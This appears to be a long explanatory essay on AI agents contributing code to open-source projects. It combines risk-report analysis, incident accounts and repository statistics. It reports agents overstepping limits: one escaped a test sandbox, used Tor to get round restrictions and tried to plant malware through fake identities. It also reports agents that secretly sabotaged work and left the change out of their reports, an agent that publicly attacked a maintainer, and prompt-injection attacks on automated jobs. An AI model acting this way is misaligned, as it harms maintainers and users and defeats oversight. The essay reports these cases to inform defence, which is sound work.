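Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) breaks the risk into how likely a model is to be misaligned, how much harm it would then do, and how much of that harm the safeguards would fail to prevent. The report argues that current models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. It describes severe misalignment across a wide range of situations as very unlikely, but expresses less certainty about misalignment that appears only in particular circumstances. The safeguards it lists include review of pull requests, so part of the company's case depends on the same sort of check that open-source maintainers use.

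Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* lists the eight pathways to catastrophe that Anthropic's report considers. One is a model planting backdoors in code to help future misaligned models. Most of the others concern AI companies and governments. Mowshowitz objects that the report leaves out sloppy code and honest mistakes, and that ruling out eight particular dangers doesn't rule out the rest. The first objection matters to maintainers because a "low" risk of sabotage doesn't imply a low risk of bad patches, which are a much more ordinary danger.

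The report also rates safeguards as "likely" to deal with several kinds of harm from use inside the company, but only "somewhat likely" to deal with catastrophic harm from outside use, though it considers that harm less likely. Mowshowitz notes that the case seems to depend mainly on spotting misalignment in the reasoning a model writes down as it works. A kernel maintainer normally receives a patch and an explanation, but not that reasoning.

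Outside checking of Anthropic's Risk Report has been limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reviewed part of it for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They worked only from the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but the review was published without redactions.

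There is better evidence that models will overstep their instructions to finish a task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately allowed Claude Mythos 5 to access the internet. The model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

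Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames the company's operational security, the models' motivated reasoning, and their willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. The models' behavior sounds more like an agent pushing hard to finish a task than one following a secret plan. In open source, the corresponding danger would be an agent that causes harm to get its patch to pass the tests.

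Some AI models have covertly sabotaged work in simulations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) placed 12 models in a fictional AI company, where each was supposed to run an experiment it had objected to. In 20 runs per model, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the work 11 times and Kimi K2.6 did so once. The other ten models never did. More often, models blocked or changed the work without permission but told the team what they had done.

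The researchers looked for situations that would provoke this behavior, so the figures don't estimate how often it happens in normal use. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. In the transcript that Lynch and colleagues describe most fully, it reported a successful run and left out the change it had made. It disclosed the change only when the project lead asked, among other things, whether anything was missing from the summary. Al Viro's insistence that somebody answer questions about a patch seems sensible here, but a model that answered honestly once might not do so the next time.

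AI developers can try to identify a model that would commit sabotage before they release it. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, published by Anthropic researchers in January 2026, describes a test of this on models they had trained to sabotage the company. The main limitation was that the sabotage was overt. A saboteur in open source would do better to write a bug that looked like an ordinary mistake.

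### An AI reviewer that misses the same flaws

A project with too many patches to review may add an AI reviewer, which helps most if it notices problems that the author and the other reviewers miss. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI reviewer is unlikely to do this when a model from the same family wrote the code, because the two models were trained on much the same data. Without a description of what the code is supposed to do, the reviewer can only check whether the code is consistent with itself.

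In a third illustrative example, two reviewers each miss 20 per cent of serious flaws. If their mistakes are independent, the second reviewer misses 20 per cent of the flaws the first missed, so 4 per cent get past both, or 2 of 50 flawed changes. If they always miss the same flaws, 10 of the 50 would get through, the same as with one reviewer. If the second reviewer caught half of what the first missed, 5 would get through.

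Real models seem to be somewhere in between. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap, especially when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. On one set of benchmarks, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. If they had picked randomly among the wrong answers on a four-option question, they would have matched a third of the time. These were mostly multiple-choice tests, though, which are a different task from finding a bug in a patch.

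*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), which comes closer to code review, compared the defects that pairs of AI reviewers reported. Their findings overlapped by 52.2 per cent when both reviewers used the same model and by 37 to 46 per cent when they used different models. A reviewer from another developer may therefore add more, although two reviewers that report different bugs can still both miss the worst one. The paper presents these figures as a description, not as a test of whether the models make the same errors.

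Even a second copy of the same model may be somewhat useful. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often fail to correct a mistake in their own output even though they can correct the same mistake when someone else presents it. So the 20 per cent in the example is the worst case. A project still needs another kind of check, such as tests based on a written specification or review by a person who understands the code.

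### The case that nothing has changed

Sceptics can reasonably reply that reviewers already treat all code as untrusted. A maintainer can reject a flaw without knowing whether it came from a tired student, a poisoned dataset or a scheming model. Any of them could produce the same few lines, and guessing the motive from the code may waste time, as Greg Kroah-Hartman's mistake about the later Minnesota patches suggests. On this view, maintainers should keep asking whether they understand the change and whether it is correct.

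That is good advice for judging one patch, but it doesn't give the reviewer in the first example any more time. The sceptic can answer that nobody has to review 12 patches a week, since an unmerged patch can't do any harm. A firm limit would indeed keep the extra flaws out, but it would also keep out anything useful in the two patches the reviewer turned away, which could leave a security hole unfixed.

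In the second example, reviewers let through 30 flaws instead of 10 when the volume of changes triples, even if they distrust every change equally and never hurry. But many patches repair old bugs, which strengthens the sceptic's argument. With hurried reviewers, the extra 2,000 changes bring in 35 more serious flaws. If those changes also remove more than 35 existing flaws of similar severity, the software ends up safer.

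The third example is harder for the sceptic to answer. If a project replaces one of its two human reviewers with a copy of the model that wrote the patch, it still has two reviewers on paper. But it could miss more harmful code, even if it is as suspicious of patches as before.

In practice, projects don't treat all code as untrusted. Linus Torvalds trusts other maintainers' judgement on most Linux patches, and Lasse Collin let Jia Tan merge changes to xz directly. Strictly treating all of Jia Tan's code as untrusted would have required someone to check the release archives as well as the public code, and Collin was the only other maintainer.

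## What AI agents have done in open-source projects

Several public incidents between June 2025 and October 2026 show what happens when AI-written code reaches a maintainer. In the earliest, the patch came from a developer the maintainer had good reason to trust, and nobody meant any harm.

### A kernel patch that an LLM wrote

At the Open Source Summit in June 2025, Sasha Levin discussed a patch in Linux 6.15 that carried Levin's name. An LLM had written all of it, including the accompanying explanation, according to Corbet's *Supporting kernel development with large language models* (2025). Levin had reviewed and tested the patch before sending it, so it was AI-assisted rather than the work of an agent acting alone.

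The patch replaced a hand-made lookup table in the kernel's tracing code with the kernel's standard one. The standard table's size is given as an exponent of two, so 128 had to become 7. The LLM made that change correctly and removed a step that the new table didn't need. Levin presented this as the kind of small, well-defined task that LLMs do well.

On the day Corbet's article came out, a reader noticed a mistake in the patch. The old table had a marker that made the kernel store it with other data that rarely changes, which can make reading slightly faster. The patch dropped the marker with no mention of the change, although a version of the standard table with the marker already existed. Another reader thought the loss would make little difference and might even be an improvement.

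Three days later the maintainer who had accepted the patch, posting as nevets, wrote that this was the first they had heard of its origin. They had thought at the time that it looked like the output of some script, and had considered asking. They missed the deleted marker because they believed Levin had written the code and would not have removed the marker lightly without mentioning it. They wrote that they would have looked harder if they had known. That is easy to say in hindsight, and Levin, who wrote the kernel's standard table, had missed the mistake too. Still, the account plausibly shows how trust in an author affects a review, because the maintainer assumed that somebody who knew the code had decided to delete the marker, when nobody had.

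Levin asked why AI-written patches should need a label when kernel developers had been submitting patches made with simpler tools for over a decade. The maintainer replied that people who use those tools normally say so, for example by including the script so that others can check it. The exchange contributed to kernel developers' long debate about disclosure.

### An agent that attacked a maintainer

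In February 2026 a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun sent a pull request to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. It proposed a minor speed-up in response to a task labelled "Good first issue". In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Willison (2026) wrote that the request was clearly AI-generated and that the crab and lobster emojis on the account's profile suggested it ran on OpenClaw, a program for operating personal AI agents. Scott Shambaugh, one of matplotlib's maintainers, closed the request. Mossdorf reported in *WTF* that Shambaugh referred to the agent's website when explaining why.

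The agent, which went by the name MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to a blog post accusing Shambaugh of gatekeeping. According to the post, Shambaugh had closed the request "Not because it was wrong" but because the maintainer believed that "AI agents aren't welcome contributors". 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes the post at some length. The news site Ars Technica had to withdraw its own report on the affair because it contained quotes that an AI had made up.

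Shambaugh published a four-post series in response. The first post, on The Shamblog, describes the agent's post as an attempt to damage Shambaugh's reputation and shame the maintainer into accepting the code. Outsiders cannot easily establish whether the agent had any such purpose. LLM training data includes many aggrieved posts by people whose work was rejected, and the model may simply have produced another, but the pressure on the maintainer is much the same either way.

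It is also unclear how much a person was involved. At first nobody knew who owned the agent. Its operator later came forward anonymously and said that the agent had very little supervision, used LLMs from several providers and ran on a schedule, according to The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. An anonymous operator has an obvious reason to play down their part. 404 Media was sceptical of claims about autonomous agents generally, and pointed to Moltbook, a social network supposedly for AI agents, where much of the activity came from people pretending to be AIs.

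If the operator's version of events is right, though, the case is awkward for maintainers because the agent could reply at any length while the person running it was hardly paying attention. Al Viro's rule for kernel patches was that somebody must be able to answer questions about them. Lasse Collin, the maintainer of xz, gave way to complaints from what were probably a few invented users. An agent can write a personal complaint after every refusal, with almost no effort from whoever runs it.

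### Accounts that collect merged patches

People were padding their GitHub records before agents could do it for them. *Reputation Farming Using Closed Github Issues / PRs* (Pursell, 2024) describes accounts that maintainers were reporting in June 2024. These accounts commented on or approved issues and pull requests that projects had already closed, which made them appear to have contributed to those projects. A maintainer who opened the closed requests could see that the accounts had added nothing of substance.

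An account called Kai Gritun, which came to notice in February 2026, wrote code that open-source projects accepted. Looking for more projects to work on, it emailed Nolan Lawson, who maintains the JavaScript database PouchDB. It introduced itself as "an autonomous AI agent" with at least six merged pull requests in OpenClaw. Lawson worked for Socket, a software security company, which warned publicly that agents like this could make it easier to attack important software, according to CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026).

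The account had opened more than 100 pull requests in two weeks. Two of the projects that merged its code were Nx, a tool for building software, and a plugin for ESLint, which checks JavaScript code. Apostol reported in *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* that the account had not told these projects it was an AI. It was also emailing maintainers to ask for paid work, using the merged code as a reference, and offering cryptocurrency-related services.

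Somebody presumably hoped to make money from it, and there may be no more sinister motive. Socket warned about what such a record could make possible later. In the xz case, Collin accepted four patches from Jia Tan in about six months. Kai Gritun claimed more than four from a single project and had others elsewhere.

But Jia Tan stayed with one small project, talked to its maintainer and took over the dull work. An account that spreads its patches over many projects gets an impressive profile page without getting to know anybody. That may make a stranger view its next patch more favorably, but it is far from enough to earn commit rights, unless a project grants them based on a profile page. An agent could perhaps do what Jia Tan did if its operator assigned it to one project and waited, and that operator would have no reason to let it email a security company's employee.

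### Attacks on a project's automated jobs

Many projects run automated jobs whenever somebody opens a pull request or an issue. A job might test the code, add a label or ask an LLM for a review. Some jobs have permission to change the project itself, so anyone who controls one of those jobs may be able to do so without the maintainers' approval.

In early 2026, an account called hackerbot-claw searched open-source repositories for automated jobs to attack. It described itself as an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Between 27 February and 2 March, it opened 16 pull requests and 2 issues and posted 8 comments in nine repositories belonging to six organisations. Datadog's *When an AI agent came knocking* (2026) describes attacks on two of the monitoring company's repositories. One targeted an automated job that had permission to write to the repository. The other used prompt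 injection in the text of issues.

Datadog detected both attacks with its own LLM-based system for reviewing pull requests. This supports AI review, though the account comes from Datadog itself. The attacks may also have been easier to detect than a subtle bug, because they contained commands that don't belong in an ordinary contribution. A project without an AI reviewer can still reduce its risk, even if nobody recognises an attack, by removing write permission from jobs that only need to read and keeping any LLM that reads strangers' text away from jobs that need to write.

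Hackerbot-claw's description of itself may be inaccurate. A person could have picked the targets and had the agent carry out the rest, or done everything with a script. The difference would not have mattered to the owner of a badly protected job.

### An agent that tried to plant malware

The most serious case comes from the July 2026 test in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) let AI agents use the internet while they worked on a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. One agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, went outside the simulation and tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) sets out what it did:

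- It looked up the project's maintainers and opened a pull request containing the malicious code.
- It created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the request.
- When someone challenged the request in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless, and considered carrying on under a new name.
- It sent messages and files to real people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.
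- It tried to leave instructions where other AI systems might find them and carry them out.

SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the maintainer of the myNetwork project that an AI agent's pull request contained a program for installing malware, and that the agent then used a second account to try to discredit Demir. The maintainer refused the code.

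AISI found out separately on 28 July, when its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent had been using Tor to get round some restrictions on GitHub. AISI stopped the tests and isolated the machines within an hour. It then worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users the agent had dealt with. It also began building tighter network controls and live monitoring for its tests. AISI has found no resulting harm.

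The invented supporters resemble those in the xz attack, but this attempt took at most four days, while Jia Tan's took more than two years. The haste probably helped the defenders. Jia Tan had a long record of good work before adding the backdoor, and a suspicious student would have found little wrong with the early patches.

Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone or attack an open-source project. AISI concluded that it did these things to complete its task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had led agents to believe that the challenge had no solution within its intended scope, which probably encouraged them to look outside it. But agents also behaved this way in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI could not tell when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or to what extent it thought the situation was part of a fictional exercise.

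This is the closest public case to an AI planting a backdoor in critical software on its own initiative, but the code did not get into the project, and AISI describes the project only as publicly used, not as critical. There is no confirmed public case of an AI succeeding at this in a project that much of the world depends on. That is only mildly reassuring, because the xz backdoor was discovered only because it slowed logins. If an AI has planted a backdoor that causes no delay, it may not have been found yet.

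### Why these cases do not give a rate

AISI's figures seem to be a start towards estimating how often AI agents take unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Agents did so in 10 of 122 test runs across seven models. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of those 10, out of its 43 runs (about one in five), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other, out of its 35.

Agents did not decide independently to misbehave in each of the nine runs behind the one-in-five figure. AISI counted 19 separate actions but traced most of them to a single line of activity by one agent. One agent also left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for using the accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. AISI also ran the test under conditions ordinary users do not get, with the filters off and a very hard task, so the figure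 is weak evidence of how an agent would behave when asked to fix a bug.

Outside the laboratory, rates can't be calculated because nobody knows how many agents are sending patches, or how many of their patches maintainers have merged without knowing an agent wrote them. The other cases are little help in estimating these numbers, because they came to light through what the people or agents involved made public. Levin described the kernel patch in a talk, Kai Gritun said in an email that it was an AI agent, MJ Rathbun had a website, and hackerbot-claw advertised the model it was running on. An operator who wanted to stay hidden would tell the agent not to identify itself and would leave out other signs, such as the crab emojis.

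Projects have merged AI-written code without knowing its origin, and an agent without instructions to do so has tried to deceive a maintainer into accepting harmful code. One well-documented instance is enough to show that each of these can happen. Finding out whether either is common would require counting contributions, including the uneventful ones.

### Torvalds's page-cache patches

In October 2026, Linus Torvalds published a series of eight AI-written patches in a separate branch of his repository whose name ends in "with-llm". According to Rudra (2026), in *Linus Torvalds Says He Likes Using AI*, the accompanying message credits Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the code, the test programs, a draft of the message and the review behind its list of known problems, all under Torvalds's direction. Torvalds ran the measurements himself.

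The patches deal with the page cache, the kernel's in-memory copy of recently read files. At present, a program reading from the cache updates a counter before it reads, so that the kernel won't reuse that memory, and again afterwards to release it. When many threads (parts of a program running at the same time) read the same file, they all have to update the same counter, which slows them down. Matthew Wilcox, another kernel developer, raised the problem in 2024.

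Torvalds's version removes the hold. Instead, it waits a short time before reusing memory that leaves the cache, so that any code still reading that memory can finish. This leaves a little more memory idle.

Linus Torvalds's first AI-assisted Linux kernel patch raised the speed of eight threads reading one file on his laptop from about 10 million reads a second to between 30 and 33 million, with some security protections turned off. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds posts his first AI-assisted patch to the Linux kernel* reports a much larger gain, 23-fold, on an artificial workload. *Malgré les réticences, Linus Torvalds publie son premier correctif pour le noyau*, on the French site Developpez, says the real effect should be far smaller and benefit mainly servers.

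Suppose a server spends 5 per cent of its time on reads of this kind. Making them 23 times faster cuts that to about 0.2 per cent of the original time, so the whole job still takes about 95 per cent as long as before. That saving would matter to someone running ten thousand servers, but hardly anyone else would notice it.

The risk is harder to measure than the speed, and the benchmark doesn't help assess it. If the kernel reused a piece of memory while a program was still copying from it, the program could end up with the wrong data, possibly somebody else's. Programmers call this a race condition, a fault that appears only when two things happen in an unlucky order. Tests can run for days without triggering it, so a reviewer has to work through the ways memory can leave the cache and check that the delay always protects a program that is still copying.

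Claude Code wrote the patches and also did the review that produced the list of known problems. The list is useful, but a model reviewing its own work may well miss what it missed the first time. Torvalds is about as well qualified as anyone to catch the rest. He has long maintained that AI is "just another tool" (Brown 2027, *Zack's Kernel News*). He said in Prague that October that he really liked using it, though he also called the load it puts on maintainers a real problem.

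Most patches reach Torvalds through a maintainer who has already agreed to them. When Torvalds is the author, nobody above him can refuse them, so developers further down the chain have to tell him if something is wrong. According to Golberg (2026), in *Le créateur de Linux a utilisé Claude Code*, Torvalds gave the patch series no target release and had merged none of it by 13 October, so developers had time to read it first.

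## What repository data show about volume and review

Researchers have counted agents' contributions mainly on GitHub. GitHub reported that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026, according to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026), a review of how software projects are responding to coding agents. That total covers the whole site, and most of those requests probably had nothing to do with critical software.

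### How researchers find agents' pull requests

Most of the research uses AIDev, a public dataset of 932,791 pull requests in 116,211 repositories. At GitHub's June 2026 rate, agents would open that many in less than two days. The pull requests come from five coding agents (OpenAI's Codex, GitHub's Copilot, Anthropic's Claude Code, Cursor and Devin) and were collected in 2025, so the results below mostly describe agents as they were then. The models behind them have improved a lot since.

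Researchers find agents' work by searching GitHub for traces that the tools leave. Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026) list such searches in *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* For Codex, Copilot and Cursor, the search looks for a branch (a separate line of changes) whose name begins with the tool's name, such as "codex/". For Claude Code, it looks for the words "Co-Authored-By: Claude". If a developer renames the branch or deletes the credit line, the search misses that work.

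The traces show which tool was used but not how much of the work the person using it did. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) points out that AIDev does not separate agents working on their own from agents that a person called on for help. The dataset therefore mixes changes that nobody read before submission with changes that a developer checked line by line.

Many studies use only AIDev's more popular repositories, those with at least 100 GitHub stars. This leaves 33,596 pull requests in 2,807 repositories, or 3.6 per cent of the full dataset's pull requests.

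### How many maintainers merge

Maintainers merge most of the agent pull requests they decide on. In repositories with at least 500 stars, *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found that maintainers had merged 6,774 of 11,048 closed requests, or 61 per cent. In Cynthia and colleagues' sample, which includes repositories with as few as 100 stars and excludes Devin, the figure is 72 per cent (6,819 of 9,427). Bug fixes seem to be rejected more often. *VeeReview* (2026) cites a study that found that 46 per cent of agents' proposed fixes were rejected.

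Agents' pull requests are sometimes rejected for reasons other than the quality of their code. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes a study in which researchers manually examined rejected pull requests from agents. Most had failed because reviewers abandoned them, because they duplicated other work, or because the code did not build or pass its tests. Some were only experiments. Cynthia and colleagues found a case in which a developer asked Copilot for a draft design, looked at the first output, cancelled the job and closed the pull request. This counts as a rejection, although only the developer who requested the code had judged it.

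Maintainers merge people's pull requests more often than agents' pull requests in the same repositories. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* cites a comparison in which projects merged developers' Claude Code pull requests less often than ones the same developers had written themselves, so the gap may not be due only to differences between the people who use agents and those who don't.

*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined the source of the gap by comparing 1,059 agent pull requests, almost all by Devin, with 953 human ones in five repositories. Maintainers merged 41 per cent of the agents' requests and 80 per cent of the people's. Someone other than the author had approved 35 per cent of the agents' requests and 53 per cent of the people's. Once approved, requests from the two groups were merged at nearly the same rate, 95 per cent for agents and 96 per cent for people.

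By these percentages, maintainers merged about 33 of every 100 agent requests after an outside approval and 8 without one. For human requests, the figures are about 51 and 29. The approval step accounts for 18 points of the 39-point gap. The other 21 points come from requests merged without an outside approval, mostly because human authors merged their own work. More than half of the gap therefore has to do with who may merge, and the rest with how reviewers judged the request. Even at the approval step, the data can't show whether the agents' code was worse or reviewers were more suspicious of it.

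The same paper found that acceptance depends on who submits the agent's work. The person running Codex, Cursor or Claude Code can usually merge the result, and projects accept these fixes much as they accept a maintainer's own. Copilot, Devin and Google's Jules submit through bot accounts. Acceptance of their work rises with the repository's past experience of the particular agent, so maintainers seem to treat that experience as something like a track record. An agent's record is a less reliable guide than a person's, because its developer can replace the model behind it overnight.

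### How much review agents' code gets

*Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) compared 6,618 human pull requests with the 33,596 agent pull requests from AIDev's popular repositories. More review activity was associated with a higher chance of merging for people and a lower one for agents. A person who gets many comments may be working towards a version that the maintainer will accept, whereas many comments on an agent's request may just reflect problems with it. Reviewers also go through more rounds with AI-generated code than with human code, according to an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) cite in *Plausible Is Not Enough*.

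Estimates of how much agent code gets no human review at all range widely:

- 61 per cent of agent requests had no record of human review, in a study that *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites.
- 78 per cent of the merged requests in Cynthia and colleagues' sample had no review comments (5,318 of 6,819).
- 11 per cent of closed requests in repositories with at least 500 stars had no human comment of any kind (1,249 of 11,048).

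These figures conflict less than they seem. Some reviewers may read a change and approve it without commenting, so the 78 per cent may overstate how much code went unread. The 11 per cent is probably too low, because a single remark from the person running the agent would count as a human comment. Bigger projects also have more people to review changes. The third figure is likely the closest to critical software, though many critical libraries have few stars and only one maintainer.

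Cynthia and colleagues also compared core developers, roughly the top fifth by share of a project's past authoring and reviewing, with other developers. Core developers used agents more for documentation and tests, where mistakes tend to do less damage. Other developers used them evenly across bug fixes, new features, documentation and tests, and some used agents far more than anyone else. Core developers took part in slightly more review discussion. They were also more likely to make sure the project's automatic checks had passed before merging, while other developers more often merged without running any checks. On average, 74 per cent of agents' pull requests were merged without changes.

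The comparison leaves out the contributors who worry maintainers most. To make sure that developers' experience came before their use of agents, Cynthia and colleagues dropped anyone who had not opened a pull request before January 2025, so the occasional contributors in the sample already knew how to work on GitHub without an agent. The researchers also dropped people who had used agents in more than one repository, which would have excluded an account like Kai Gritun that worked on many projects at once.

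Fewer studies follow the code after the merge. *Who Finishes the Job?* cites one in which 22.7 per cent of the agent-introduced problems detected by automatic code-checking tools were still in the latest version of the software. Another found that developers change agent-written code less often than human code, but that when they do, they are more often correcting it than adapting it to new needs. They may change it less because it is good or because they are reluctant to work on it. The larger share of corrections is weak evidence of quality problems.

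### Faros's figures from inside companies

Faros AI, which sells software for analysing developers' work, used telemetry (automatically collected activity records) from 22,000 developers to compare each organisation's period of lowest AI use with its period of highest use. It found that the median time a pull request spent in review rose by 441.5 per cent and that merges without any review rose by 31.3 per cent, according to Treude and Baltes.

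The first figure means that a typical review took 5.4 times as long, so a five-hour review would take 27 hours. If reviewers were already near capacity, review times could rise that much without anyone working more slowly. Time in review includes the days when a request sits unread, so it is a poor measure of how carefully anyone looked, and a quick merge is just as ambiguous.

The second figure is a relative increase. If one merge in ten had no review before, a 31.3 per cent rise in that share would make it about one in eight. If Faros counted unreviewed merges rather than their share of all merges, the number could have gone up because developers merged more.

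Comparing each organisation with itself is better than comparing keen adopters with reluctant ones, but a company may also have hired people, changed its rules or taken on bigger projects between the two periods. Faros's customers are organisations that pay for analytics and can assign staff to review code, so their experience may not carry over to volunteers. Faros also has something to sell to managers who worry about slow reviews. Treude and Baltes examined 50 documents about the pressure on pull requests and found that most of the measurements in them came from vendors.

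### The Linux kernel's own counts

AIDev has little bearing on the kernel, whose developers send patches by email. They keep their own statistics, and the number of newcomers has changed the most. Linux 7.0 had 489 first-time contributors, according to Corbet (2026), in *Development statistics for the 7.0 kernel*. That was about half as many again as the 335 in 6.12, in late 2024, or the 310 in 6.16, in July 2025, which Corbet (2025) had counted in *Some 6.16 development statistics*. The number had been growing steadily since 6.14, and six months after 7.0 it was much higher again:

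| Release | Date | Commits | Developers | First-time contributors | Newcomers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.16 | July 2025 | 14,639 | 2,057 | 310 | 15% |
| 7.0 | April 2026 | 14,251 | 2,362 | 489 | 21% |
| 7.3 | October 2026 | 18,765 | 3,021 | 807 | 27% |

In April the kernel had more contributors than the summer before, but no more patches. By October it had many more of both. Corbet thought it likely that quite a few of the newcomers were using LLMs to find bugs and write patches they would have struggled to write alone, but he called this guesswork. A reader suggested that AI may also have explained the kernel's code to people who could not have followed it before. These two uses of AI should worry a maintainer to very different degrees, but the table doesn't distinguish between them.

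Torvalds merged 19,671 commits during the merge window for Linux 7.4, up from 16,267 for 7.3, according to a count quoted in *Linux 7.4's Merge Window is Huge* (Rudra, 2026). Torvalds attributed this mainly to AI tools, but thought some developers might also have hurried to get work into a version they expected to receive long-term support.

Torvalds (2026) announced the second test version of Linux 7.4 on 8 November 2026 in *Linux 7.4-rc2*, writing that "much of this was driven by various AI fixes" and proposing to take this for granted from then on instead of repeating it. The Tom's Hardware headline *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* changed "much" to "most". Torvalds is better placed than almost anyone to judge, but he was giving an impression and offered no count. He also wrote that the longest part of the list of changed files came from Coccinelle, a tool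 much older than LLMs that makes the same small edit throughout the code without using AI.

Torvalds also reported that Alexei Starovoitov, who maintains BPF, the part of the kernel that lets users load small programs into it, had said that fixes there were now arriving faster than new bug reports. If so, AI tools may be working through a limited stock of old bugs, and some of the current surge may be temporary. Torvalds thought that most other areas had not reached that point and advised readers not to expect it soon. Three weeks later, the fifth test version was still full of fixes, as González (2026) reported in *Linus Torvalds lanza Linux 7.4-rc5 con una avalancha de correcciones*.

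The networking developers measure review as well as patches. *netdev development stats for 7.1* (Kicinski, 2026) compares the cycle that ended in April 2026 with the one for 6.18, the last release of 2025's busy season. In the later cycle, the core maintainers committed 1.6 per cent more changes, while the mailing list carried 21 per cent more messages a day from 12 per cent more people. Of the people posting patches, 107 had never had one accepted, up from 76, and another 61 had had their first accepted within the previous three months, up from 33. Maintainers did much more work for almost the same amount of merged code. Some of that work no doubt kept bad patches out, which a count of merged code doesn't measure.

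Someone from a different company than the author had reviewed 42.9 per cent of the changes, the lowest share Kicinski had recorded. In the winter of 2024–25 the share was 51.7 per cent, according to the netdev statistics for that cycle. That was already a drop from the previous cycle, and it happened before Claude Code and Codex came out, so coding agents can't be the whole explanation.

The average number of versions for a series of related patches also rose, from 1.96 to 2.24, in the 7.0 cycle, the first in which an AI reviewer read every networking submission. The average for patches sent singly fell slightly. In *netdev development stats for 7.0 (and some AI review thoughts)*, Kicinski attributed the rise to the AI reviewer catching more problems, so it doesn't necessarily mean that patches are getting worse.

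So many patches come in that Kicinski now relies on a program to rank them, partly by statistics on how much reviewing the author's company does. Patches from a company that posts more than it reviews may wait up to two days longer.

### Later bugs in AI-assisted kernel patches

None of these counts measures whether AI-assisted kernel patches cause more trouble later. There seem to be no public figures on how often developers have fixed or reverted these patches, or how often the patches have broken something that used to work. The missing marker in Levin's patch is one documented mistake among an unknown number of patches.

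The kernel's records would in principle allow such a study, because a bug fix normally includes a line naming the commit that caused the bug. A researcher could compare how often those lines name commits with an Assisted-by line and commits without one.

Too few commits in Linux 7.0 were labelled as AI-assisted to show whether such patches need more fixes than others. Only 31 of the 14,251 commits, about 0.2 per cent, had an Assisted-by line, and Corbet thought it had been clear for a while that many contributors were leaving it out. Suppose that 5 per cent of ordinary commits later need a fix, a figure invented for this example. At that rate, one would expect one or two fixes among 31 commits, with a 20 per cent chance of none. If AI-assisted patches needed fixes twice as often, one would expect about three. A sample of 31 is too small to tell those rates apart with any confidence. Even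 a larger sample could make AI-assisted patches look safer than they are, because the people who add the line are probably more conscientious than those who don't.

### What the counts miss

Undisclosed AI use distorts comparisons between agents and people as well as the totals, because some of the "human" requests contain AI-written code that left no trace. *Merged, Not Measured* removed AI-assisted requests from the human side of one of its comparisons, but only those that were recognised. If reviewers do treat visible AI code more harshly, hidden AI code will have escaped that treatment and raised the human score.

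How visible an agent is also affects its weight in the data. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) counts 8,106 bug-fix pull requests in AIDev's popular repositories, of which 4,338 came from Codex and only 115 from Claude Code. Part of that difference may come from how easily a search finds each tool. Whatever the cause, an average across all agents in this sample largely reflects Codex.

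AI contributions to the kernel are hard to measure, partly because it is unclear what to count. TNW's *Torvalds joked that AI made Linux 7.3-rc2 this big, and nobody checked* distinguishes AI tools that write code from those that find bugs, which lead to many small fixes that people may write themselves. Kicinski's team also noticed that some people behind semi-automated fixes were sharing an email address, so the number of contributors is uncertain too.

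Small repositories make up most of AIDev. More than 96 per cent of its pull requests are outside the 2,807 popular repositories, at an average of about eight per repository. In many of these small repositories, the person who instructed the agent may also be the one who merges the result. In such cases, a high acceptance rate shows that people are satisfied with the work they requested. It doesn't show whether the maintainers of a library that banks rely on would accept a stranger's patch, and even the 100-star repositories are only a rough guide to that.

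Some review has also moved to where researchers can't see it. Zed, which makes a code editor, has built Delta, a tool in which developers review changes inside their conversations with an agent. By mid-September 2026, 33 people had made 570 changes to Delta itself this way, without opening pull requests. If developers review a change this way and then open a pull request, a researcher would find no comments on it and might record the change as unreviewed. Treude and Baltes point out that Faros's count of unreviewed merges could keep rising for this reason even if somebody had read every line.

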